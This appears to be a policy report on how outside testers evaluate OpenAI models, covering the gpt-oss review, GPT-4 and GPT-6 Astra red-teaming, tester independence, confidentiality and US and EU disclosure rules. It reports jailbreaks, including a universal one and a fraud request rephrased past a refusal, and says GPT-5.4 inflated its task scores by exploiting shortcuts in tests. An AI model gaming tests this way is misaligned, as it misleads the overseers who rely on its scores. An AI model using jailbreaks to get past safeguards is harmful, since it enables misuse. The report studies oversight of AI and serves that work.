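The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests is much better documented. OpenAI's staff trained the downloadable model to cause harm to see how dangerous it could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the version they used as a near-final checkpoint with similar capabilities to the released model. The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had one hour to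 question the paper's authors.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered highly urgent. The table gives examples of recommendations that OpenAI acted on and ones that it didn't.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's decision | What it did, or its reason for declining |
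|---|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Adopted | Added relevant training data and a similar test built from unpublished procedures |
| Separate refusals from genuine failures | Adopted | Reported refusal rates before and after the harmful training |
| Bring the virology test up to date | Adopted | Ran the final set of 322 questions |
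| Let the model make several attempts on every test and keep the best | Declined | Had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for dangerous capability | Declined | It measured something the other tests missed |
| Compare results with closed models, scoring their refusals as zero | Declined | Closed models rarely refused the harmless substitute questions, so the comparison would reveal little |

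The three declined recommendations in the table are the urgent ones. OpenAI does not publish its reasons for declining the other eight, although METR (2025) confirms that it received explanations for those of its own recommendations that OpenAI declined.

A developer may consider a recommendation carefully and still refuse it, because recommendations can conflict. METR wanted OpenAI to check ProtocolQA more carefully and justify its use, while another recommendation was to drop it from the criteria, so OpenAI had to choose between them. The totals also weight all recommendations equally, so a clearer sentence in the paper counts as much as a new test.

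METR published its own account two months after the card, so readers can check OpenAI's version against it. METR made 17 of the recommendations and writes that the card credits OpenAI with adopting nine of them, but the entries in METR's own table add up to eight. The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria on when a model reaches "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI lists "clarified the preparedness criteria" among the recommendations it adopted. METR considers the request only partly addressed, because OpenAI never published the criteria. OpenAI first told METR that it used "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them.

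At least one of the adopted changes affected the scores. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. METR had concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier model, o3, had not beaten experts. The result on this test could therefore determine whether OpenAI classed a model as "High". In the published results, every model scored below the median expert's 42 per cent on ProtocolQA and below the 36.4 per cent threshold on TroubleshootingBench, which appears to be the new test the reviewers had asked for. The review gave OpenAI better evidence for its conclusion, which stayed the same.

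The reviewers' influence on the release is much harder to see, partly because OpenAI limited what they could recommend. Their suggestions had to concern the tests and be achievable within 14 business days. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the model's weights. It learned that its recommendations went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such tests. OpenAI's online summary, *gpt-oss model card*, reports that the group concluded gpt-oss did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity even after the harmful training. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how close the model came or whether any recommendation could have changed the group's conclusion.

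METR's account originally also cited differences between the published paper and an earlier draft when it discussed OpenAI's response on the criteria. METR removed this at the request of OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential. METR says the edit did not alter its conclusions, but comparing a draft from before a review with the text published afterward is one of the most direct ways to show what the reviewers changed.

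SecureBio also tested the model, and its result shows how a developer's later work can change what an outside finding means. SecureBio found that the harmfully trained gpt-oss generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1‑0528, then the strongest downloadable model to compare it with. Taken alone, this suggested that the release might give malicious users something new. But two more downloadable models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the testing. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them itself and decided that it would not significantly advance what was already available. On one set of questions, OpenAI gave gpt-oss web access and harmful training but gave the two rivals neither. This probably made the rivals look weaker than they were, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI does not report that SecureBio checked the new comparison.

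### Nathan Labenz and the GPT‑4 list

OpenAI thanks 41 GPT‑4 testers by name, in alphabetical order. They include Nathan Labenz, who says the company removed him from the red team. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* puts the number of experts at more than 50, so at least ten are not named.

By his account, he was removed some weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI published the acknowledgments the following March and thanked him in the same way as everyone else. The credit is accurate, but it doesn't mention the dispute or his warnings.

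Nathan Labenz writes that he asked OpenAI whether it had set conditions for releasing GPT‑4, and that it would not tell him. He then approached a board member, who had seen a demonstration of the model but had not used it. Another red-teamer told OpenAI about the conversation, and the company removed Labenz from the red team on a video call soon afterwards. His account gives OpenAI's side only in his own retelling, in which staff objected to his outside contacts and told the board member that he was not to be trusted. She thanked him and said she would pursue the matter internally.

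Labenz also kept testing after he left and repeated one of his own tests, a kind of follow-up that system cards rarely include. During the red-teaming, he had written a request for help with targeted fraud. He says it worked on every version of GPT‑4 until GPT‑4 Turbo, released in November 2023, which refused it but complied with a subtler one. He thought OpenAI could have fixed this at modest cost. A single request is weak evidence about the safeguards as a whole, and the eventual refusal may have had nothing to do with his report. Still, his account suggests that OpenAI released GPT‑4 with a weakness that one of its credited testers had already found.

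He praises OpenAI for other decisions. It launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT‑3.5, which he took as a very good sign because the company was trying out its safety controls on a less capable model first. It later committed to independent audits, which he had recommended in his red-team report. He does not claim that his recommendation was the reason, and the acknowledgments can't show whether it was.

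### Findings and fixes in the GPT‑6 Astra card

The GPT‑6 Astra card of September 2026 clearly shows red-teaming that led to a fix, but it was OpenAI's own testers who found the new jailbreaks that prompted the company to add protections. The four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, though they may have reported more minor ones. If OpenAI fixed those, the firms had more influence than their result suggests.

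OpenAI could also have acted on the UK AI Security Institute's warning about missing summaries of Astra's reasoning. A reader can learn from the warning what was wrong with the version the institute tested, but not whether OpenAI fixed it before release. A delayed release would be even harder to detect, because a reader would need to know the date OpenAI first planned and why it changed.

### What developers could publish safely

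Developers can reasonably object that detailed records of fixes would help attackers. Ahmad and colleagues warn that publicizing a little-known jailbreak can speed up its misuse, and they recommend tight control of such information and responsible disclosure. That risk is a good reason to withhold the exact request a tester used, and to say little about a serious weakness that still exists.

It is a much weaker reason to withhold the history of a finding. OpenAI described the voice problem in GPT‑4o without explaining how to cause it, and Anthropic printed Apollo's advice in Apollo's own words. For each serious finding, a developer could usually publish:

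- the general type of problem and how severe the tester thought it was;
- whether an outsider or the company's staff found it first, and when;
- the version in which the problem appeared;
- the kind of change that followed, such as new training, a filter or a limit on the product, or a statement that nothing changed;
- the result of the same test before and after the change, and who ran it;
- whether the people who approved the release had seen the finding.

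OpenAI has published the type of problem, the changes and a score for the new classifier in the case of the imitated voice. It could also publish the date of the first report, the tester's severity rating and the rate of imitation before and after training without teaching anyone to imitate a voice.

Some entries would carry more risk, because a precise description of a weakness marked "no change" would show attackers where to start. The developer could delay such an entry until it had a fix, or publish totals in the meantime. For example, it might report that outsiders found 40 serious problems before release, and that it fixed and retested 31, fixed another 6 without retesting them, and released the model with 3 unresolved. Readers would then know how often the testers' work had led to a change, and attackers would learn very little.

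## Whether a credited tester is independent of the developer

METR was only partly independent of OpenAI in its work on GPT‑5.6 Sol. It takes no money from AI companies, but it could publish its June 2026 report on the model only after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved it. METR (2026) disclosed this requirement in a "note on independence" at the top of the report.

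Independence is easier to judge when split into six questions. The table gives the usual answers for the four kinds of tester in OpenAI's cards, though individual contracts may differ.

| Question | Individual experts | Commercial firms | Non-profit evaluators | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tester? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI offers access; the evaluator can decline | OpenAI offers access; the institute can decline |
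| Who paid? | Usually OpenAI | Usually OpenAI | OpenAI offers payment; METR refuses it | The government |
| Who set the method? | OpenAI picks the first subjects; experts adapt them | The firm, sometimes jointly with OpenAI | The evaluator, with guidance from OpenAI | The institute, sometimes with material from OpenAI |
| Who could see or edit the report? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, for tests before release | OpenAI, for tests before release |
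| Who could stop publication? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, for tests before release | OpenAI or the institute |
| What other ties exist? | Research or business interests in the model | Hope of further contracts | Free use of models; competition for the same staff | Free use of models; need for future access |

The developer has the most control over the selection of testers. It can leave out a harsh critic without readers of the card knowing. A tester may also be missing by its own choice. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had early access to GPT‑5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because METR was short of capacity and already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

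### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's surveys are among the few places where developers describe these arrangements side by side. In July 2025, the institute asked whether each company had commissioned tests from organizations with no financial or governance ties to it. OpenAI said yes and added that it had paid private consultants "in some instances", though payment never depended on what they found. xAI said no. The form had no option for keeping testers anonymous, and Zhipu AI wrote in that it preferred not to name them.

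Zhipu also ticked four publication arrangements, including one under which it would reproduce an outside report without redactions and another under which it could redact the report first. Those two might have been meant for different testers. Zhipu had described only a plan to share its model, so the arrangements were presumably plans too. In the 2026 edition the company, now called Z.ai, said it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

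Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a survey question on each tester's independence that was not in the July 2025 form. Five companies returned the survey, but the published table has answers to this question only from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For each kind of tie, OpenAI listed the testers that had none.

| Tester of GPT‑5.5 or earlier models | No financial ties | No governance ties | No material commercial dependency |
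|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| METR | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Apollo Research | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Irregular | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| SecureBio | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Gray Swan | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| FAR.AI | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

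OpenAI listed Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio in the middle column but not in the other two, so those gaps look deliberate. Gray Swan and FAR.AI, a research organization, had tried to jailbreak GPT‑5.5, but OpenAI mentions neither in this answer. That could be an oversight, and it doesn't prove that OpenAI has a say in how either is run.

Elsewhere in the same survey, OpenAI describes METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular as "independent third party labs". The form defines an independent organization as one without financial or governance ties. By that definition, OpenAI's answer clearly supports the description only for METR. The other three may still be free to reach their own conclusions, but OpenAI uses "independent" more loosely than the form defines it.

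The answer also leaves out the most important figure, the share of each tester's income that comes from OpenAI. A $200,000 contract would be 2 per cent of income for a firm that earns $10 million a year but 40 per cent for one that earns $500,000, and the smaller firm would find it much harder to lose OpenAI as a client.

Google DeepMind said it checks testers for governance ties and commercial dependency before working with them. It pays them for their time and has measures to keep payment from depending on their conclusions. It named Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro but did not describe any individual tester's ties.

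The first of the eight organizations Meta named was Scale AI, which had tested how well the model resisted harmful requests. Meta had bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI in June 2025, so Scale did not meet the form's definition of independence. A reader who saw only Scale's name in a model's documentation would not notice this problem without knowing about the investment.

Apollo appears in the answers of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Irregular and SecureBio each appear in two of the three. Having several clients makes a tester less dependent on any one of them. But these clients are all large AI developers, and a tester known for being difficult could lose business from more than one.

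The institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". A long list of testers can therefore improve a developer's standing even when several of the testers have financial ties to the developer.

### Payment, free credits and repeat business

METR and Apollo have nearly opposite funding policies. METR is funded by donations, plus a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. The rule on employee donations seems stricter than it used to be. In an undated fundraising post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from such employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

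METR accepts free use of the companies' models. OpenAI gives credits to all its outside assessors and told the Future of Life Institute that it does not consider them a financial incentive, because the testers mainly use them for the evaluations. That argument is reasonable for a tester that runs only one evaluation, but weaker for METR, which also uses "significant free tokens" for its research and engineering. If a company withdrew them, METR would lose a resource for that work as well as the chance to test the company's next model. Barnes herself listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives.

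One of METR's donors is the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests OpenAI's models. When a system card credits both, any agreement between them shouldn't be treated as coming from two unconnected organizations. The donor relationship doesn't give OpenAI influence over either one.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the other side. Apollo generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price, on the grounds that evaluation should become a proper industry like the established ones. Its safeguards concern what else it will accept:

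- It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- Outside its contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Staff with a financial interest in an organization take no part in evaluating it.
- It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

These rules cover bribery and shareholdings, but a tester may still hope for another contract. Even when a payment has no conditions attached, the tester may realize that the developer might not hire it again after an unwelcome result. Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, which suggests that a tester can be blunt even when it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Because a softened report would look like any other, this one case can't show how often testers soften theirs.

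A government institute is the most financially independent tester, because its budget does not depend on the companies it tests. It still needs them to provide models before release. Its government may also want those companies to invest in the country, which could make a very critical report awkward.

Staff can also move between the two sides. Barnes writes that METR has to compete on pay with the leading AI companies to hire people who might otherwise work there. A METR researcher may therefore be testing the work of a possible future employer. System cards rarely include enough about individuals to check this. The line between developer and outside tester can also be unclear. OpenAI's credits for o1, for example, listed five recent contributors to its own GPT‑4o card with the outside testers.

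### Who sets the method

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, names "methodological independence" as something outside assessors can offer. In practice, OpenAI has some say in their methods. OpenAI says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that it gives evaluators guidance on how to get the strongest performance from its models, and that it asks those who measure capabilities to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. For GPT‑5.6 Sol, METR received a Codex setup guide written for outside assessors.

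OpenAI has a good technical reason for this. An AI agent's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and partly on how much computing the tester allows. In one set of cybersecurity exercises, the UK AI Security Institute improved performance by up to 59 per cent by raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A tester with a poor harness or a low token limit could therefore report that a model is safer than it is.

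Guidance of this kind usually makes a model look more dangerous, so it is hard to see it as an attempt to hide risks. Developers also like their models to look capable, but the Codex run is only a minimum, and a tester can also test the model with its own harness and publish both scores.

Who decides what counts as a success can matter even more. When METR tested GPT‑5.4, the first results suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. METR's reviewers then read the runs and found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If the developer had controlled the scoring, readers would have had to trust it not to pick the figure it preferred.

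OpenAI has more influence over a test of its safeguards when it supplies the test material. It gave the UK AI Security Institute malicious cybersecurity requests for testing GPT‑5.5, and the institute still found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all of them. If the institute had found nothing, readers would have needed to know whether the requests covered the most serious kinds of misuse. The same doubt applies to the four unnamed firms that tested Astra, because OpenAI set the criteria for which of their jailbreaks counted.

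Sometimes it is unclear from a card who ran a test. Under the heading "External Evaluations" in the Astra card, OpenAI writes that "we also ran robustness evaluations in collaboration with Gray Swan". The attacks came from Gray Swan's collection, but this wording suggests that OpenAI's staff took part in running them. A test provides stronger evidence when an outside firm runs it alone than when the firm shares the work with the model's developer.

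### Confidentiality and review before publication

Testers who work on unreleased models normally sign a confidentiality agreement. This is hard to avoid, since a developer won't share a secret model with someone who is free to describe it to competitors. The agreement's effect on a tester's independence depends on how much it covers and how long it lasts.

Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential material includes everything a non-public model produces and anything the tester creates or discovers by using one. A model, including any individual version or snapshot, counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the date on which the tester wants to publish. Outside testers often work on checkpoints that are never released. On a plain reading, results from those checkpoints remain confidential even after OpenAI releases the finished model.

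Under another, more generous excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work based on the generally available version without asking permission. Testers may also disclose what a law or court order requires. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so a reader can't tell which terms applied to a tester named in a particular card.

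OpenAI's review of METR's report on GPT‑5 is unusually well documented. When a reader asked what OpenAI had removed, Lucas Sato of METR listed details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. He said that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as a strong form of formal oversight.

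Only METR and OpenAI can compare the two versions, so readers have to take this on trust. The reasoning extracts are probably the most significant loss. Even if METR's conclusions stayed the same, outsiders would have had less evidence to challenge its interpretation of the model's behaviour.

The note on independence in the GPT‑5.6 Sol report has the same wording that METR had used for GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists its assessments and labels each one either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". These labels give readers more information about independence than most acknowledgments lists do.

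METR negotiated better terms for a broader assessment in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But METR had already redacted several interesting details that supported its main claims, without indicating this in its summary of the redactions or in the surrounding text.

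METR says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the design of the project and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and offered companies a "silent exit option", apparently a way to withdraw without public notice. If so, a reader could not tell whether an absent company had never joined or had left after seeing its results.

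METR refuses company money but has still disclosed this pressure, which suggests that depending on a developer for access can create much the same pressure as depending on it for fees. It would be unfair to conclude that METR is less independent than testers who have disclosed no such pressure, because they may face it too and not write about it.

Confidentiality also limits who inside a testing organization can check the work. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. This protects the developer, but fewer colleagues can question the researchers' interpretation before the report goes to the company for approval.

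With some developers, the public may never see a tester's own account. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that for Gemini 3.1 Pro it published its own high-level summaries and had the final say over them. It selected neither option that would let testers publish for themselves. OpenAI selected both, depending on the circumstances, and added that government bodies sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

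### Testing without the developer's permission

A researcher can avoid most of these restrictions by testing a model after release, as an ordinary user. The developer has not chosen or paid the researcher, and OpenAI says evaluators working independently on a released model may publish without its approval. METR assessed DeepSeek‑V3 and DeepSeek‑R1, which anyone can download, without any company involvement.

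When a model runs only on the developer's computers, the company can close a researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. AI companies' terms of service forbid many kinds of misuse, and a researcher testing whether a model will help with a crime has to act like someone who wants that help. Some researchers therefore fear that they will lose their accounts or face legal action for doing the tests or publishing them.

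Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would protect researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing weaknesses, and the technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Longpre and colleagues do not consider developers' own researcher access programmes an adequate substitute, partly because the company decides who gets in.

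Criminals could pretend to be researchers. A legal promise limited to good-faith research would not protect them, but the promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to keep, because an automated system detects the same suspicious requests from both groups. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies, or could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Either would leave less of the selection to the developer.

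Developers have since widened their bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report weaknesses. OpenAI's safety programme covers, among other things, harmful actions by AI agents and leaks of the company's proprietary information. The Future of Life Institute says Meta's bounties extend to catastrophic risks.

A bounty pays for certain findings, whereas a safe harbour would protect the researcher whether or not the finding qualified. OpenAI's rules, for example, reward a prompt injection attack only if it works at least half the time. An attack that succeeds on one attempt in ten would not qualify, but it would still be worth publishing, because someone who made 15 independent attempts would have about a 79 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

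Even a complete safe harbour would apply mainly to released products. It would not give researchers an early checkpoint, a helpful-only model or a visible chain of thought, because access to these has to come from the developer. Researchers who work without permission usually have the least material to examine, although they have the most freedom to publish.

### The case for working closely together

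Some of the access that makes a test useful comes only with time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that, as part of a longer collaboration, it gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI said this access let the UK institute test more rigorously and find weaknesses more easily.

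That is plausible. A tester who already knows the safeguards can spend a short testing period attacking them instead of working out what they are. Apollo had three days with Astra, and a newcomer might have spent the first day setting up the software. Developers are also more willing to share secrets with people who have kept them before.

The risk is that a familiar tester keeps checking the same areas, or avoids disputing one report to preserve the relationship with the developer. METR's account of its own redactions shows that a careful organization can avoid a dispute for that reason. METR has begun embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company, and these would increase both the benefits and the risk.

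The UK institute's record partly supports OpenAI's argument. After years of repeated access, it still found the universal jailbreak in GPT‑5.5, and it published a higher rate of attempted supply-chain attacks for Astra than OpenAI's card did. But the institute had public funding and its own place to publish. A small firm with neither might behave differently after as many years of access.

OpenAI's collaboration with the four unnamed firms may have made them better at attacking Astra too. Readers can't check, because they can't look up who owns the firms, how much of their income comes from OpenAI, or whether any has published a result that OpenAI disliked.

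## What laws and reporting standards require developers to disclose

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models, but none would require OpenAI to name the four firms that tried to get around GPT‑6 Astra's safeguards. A large developer only has to summarize how much outside evaluators were involved. The European Union's voluntary code of practice goes further by requiring outside testing in most cases, but most of the detail goes to a regulator instead of the public.

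| Rule | Date | Must outsiders test the model? | Must the developer disclose outside testing? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No | Yes, in summary | The summary, with some redactions allowed |
| EU code of practice | Published 10 July 2025 | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes, in detail, to the EU's AI Office | At most, a high-level summary of the risk assessment |
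| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No | Yes, in summary | The summary, with some redactions allowed |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | No, but an outsider must audit the developer's compliance | Yes, in summary | The summary and a redacted audit report |

### California's SB 53

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text of the act. The act covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must report on outside evaluators. A smaller company with an equally powerful model would have to publish the model's release date and the languages it supports, but would not have to disclose who had tested it.

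A large developer must publish its report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report has to summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card that includes this information meets the requirement.

The act defines twelve terms, but not "third-party evaluator" or "extent". A developer could presumably comply by writing that four private firms had tested its safeguards, without disclosing their names, hours or pay. It could also comply without using any outsiders. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the duty as covering evaluators' involvement "if any".

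The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of what red-teamers do. It covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with certain weapons, committed a serious crime or cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. GPT‑4o's imitation of users' voices probably wouldn't qualify, so a developer could leave that kind of testing out of its report, even if outsiders had done most of it.

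SB 53 may have more effect through a second document, the safety framework that every large developer must publish. The developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, and must then follow its own framework. A company that promises to have an outside organization test every major model for cyberattack abilities is therefore legally bound to do so, but a company can commit itself to very little by promising only to consult external experts where appropriate.

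The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company could break the law by claiming that a test took place when it didn't. It is less clear whether an accurate but uninformative credit could count as misleading.

A developer may redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. But the act does not require developers to name their testers, so a developer can leave the names out without explaining the omission.

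The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* analysis describes an earlier draft that would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers follow their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law left them out, and New York dropped a similar requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

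Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without such verification, the state may be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. It cites California's expert report on AI policy, which used the history of the tobacco industry to argue that companies can distort what the public believes even when the evidence is available. The criticism applies well to credits, because an official who reads in a card that an outside firm found no serious jailbreaks has no routine way to see what the firm told the developer. The act protects employees who report problems, so the state might still learn of a false claim from one of them.

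### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act will add another enforcer but won't require developers to disclose anything new about testers. The amended act has the same transparency report requirements as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the reports. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that a system card can serve as the report, as it can in California. A developer that already complies in California could probably use the same paragraph about its outside evaluators in both states.

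Illinois kept the audit requirement that the other two states dropped. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, and the governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026. A large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

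According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit covers the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls for complying. An auditor could do this without querying the model. If a company's framework contains few promises, a clean audit shows only that the company kept those promises.

The audit could still make credits more reliable. The act requires developers to publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved, so an auditor could presumably ask for the contracts and reports behind it. In a case like Astra's, the auditor might confirm that four firms existed, did the work and found what the developer said they found. Readers would then have some assurance about the claim without learning the firms' names.

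Illinois also has rules on who may be an auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions requirements for competence and screening for conflicts of interest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the auditor and developer must have no financial interest in each other, and that the auditor's pay must not depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the following year.

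None of these rules applies to the outsiders who test the model, so from 2028 readers may know more about the independence of the person who checked the paperwork than about that of the red-teamers credited in the system card.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Copies also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of that, so bad publicity from an audit might matter more than the fine.

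### When the EU code requires outside testing

The EU's code of practice helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The code's safety chapter is for the few developers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. They must still obey the AI Act where it applies to them, but can show compliance in other ways.

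A signatory must have independent outsiders evaluate its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The first exception covers a model "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the code. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially add to the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different dangers and know of no difference in abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify. The developer makes this judgement itself, so it also decides whether outsiders need to be involved.

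The second exception applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must take the missing evidence into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators is plausible, since METR passed up a direct evaluation of GPT‑5.5 partly because it lacked capacity. One refusal would not be enough, though, because the exception applies only if the developer can't appoint anyone suitable.

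To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and proper information security. If they need access to confidential material, they must agree to protect it. They must also be independent, which the code defines as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control.

The "dependence" test allows some financial ties. A tester with several clients, such as Apollo Research, might count as independent even if OpenAI pays for its work. The code doesn't set the share of a tester's income that would amount to dependence, so the AI Office will have to interpret the definition in borderline cases.

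### What the EU code says about access and time

The European Commission's code requires developers to give evaluators adequate access. Depending on the test, this may include the values a model computes internally, its chain of thought, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Evaluators should also receive relevant information about the training data, earlier test results, and enough computing power to repeat their runs. This is close to the deeper access Casper and colleagues argued for, although the words "as appropriate" give developers considerable discretion.

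Under the code, at least 20 business days of evaluation is appropriate for most risks and methods. Apollo had three days with Astra, but that isn't strong enough evidence to conclude that OpenAI, which has signed the code, broke its commitment. The 20 days include designing a test, fixing errors in it and analysing the results, and Apollo may have done some of this before or after its access to the model. The figure is also an example of what is adequate, and OpenAI could have relied on other evaluators to meet the requirement. Still, the gap is large enough that the AI Office could reasonably ask OpenAI to explain it.

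The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's replies without the evaluators' permission. This protects the evaluators and also the validity of the test, since a developer that could watch an evaluation in progress might train the model to pass it.

### What the AI Office learns and what the public sees

Before or when it releases a model, a signatory gives the AI Office a detailed report. In the part on outside testing, it has to include:

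- the access and other resources the evaluators received, unless the evaluators report this to the AI Office themselves;
- any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows;
- why it chose these evaluators, judged by the code's qualification criteria;
- whether and how their input informed the decision to go ahead;
- if there were no outside evaluators, which exception applied.

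A system card with all of this would answer most of the questions the Astra card leaves open. The fourth item is especially useful because it requires the developer to describe how the evaluators' work affected the decision. A developer could still write only that the evaluators' findings had "informed" the decision, but the AI Office could then ask for more.

The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these samples to see whether a test resembles a real danger, which they couldn't tell from a score alone.

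Under the code's non-endorsement statement, which reverses OpenAI's, a developer that includes an evaluator's report does not implicitly endorse it. The developer can therefore pass on a critical report without accepting its conclusions, which removes one reason to ask for a milder version. Evaluators also keep control over the publication of their findings.

Developers have to publish very little of this. A signatory must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information. The code's requirements for this summary do not mention outside evaluators. OpenAI's Astra card has seven sections on named organizations, which is more than the code would require OpenAI to publish about them.

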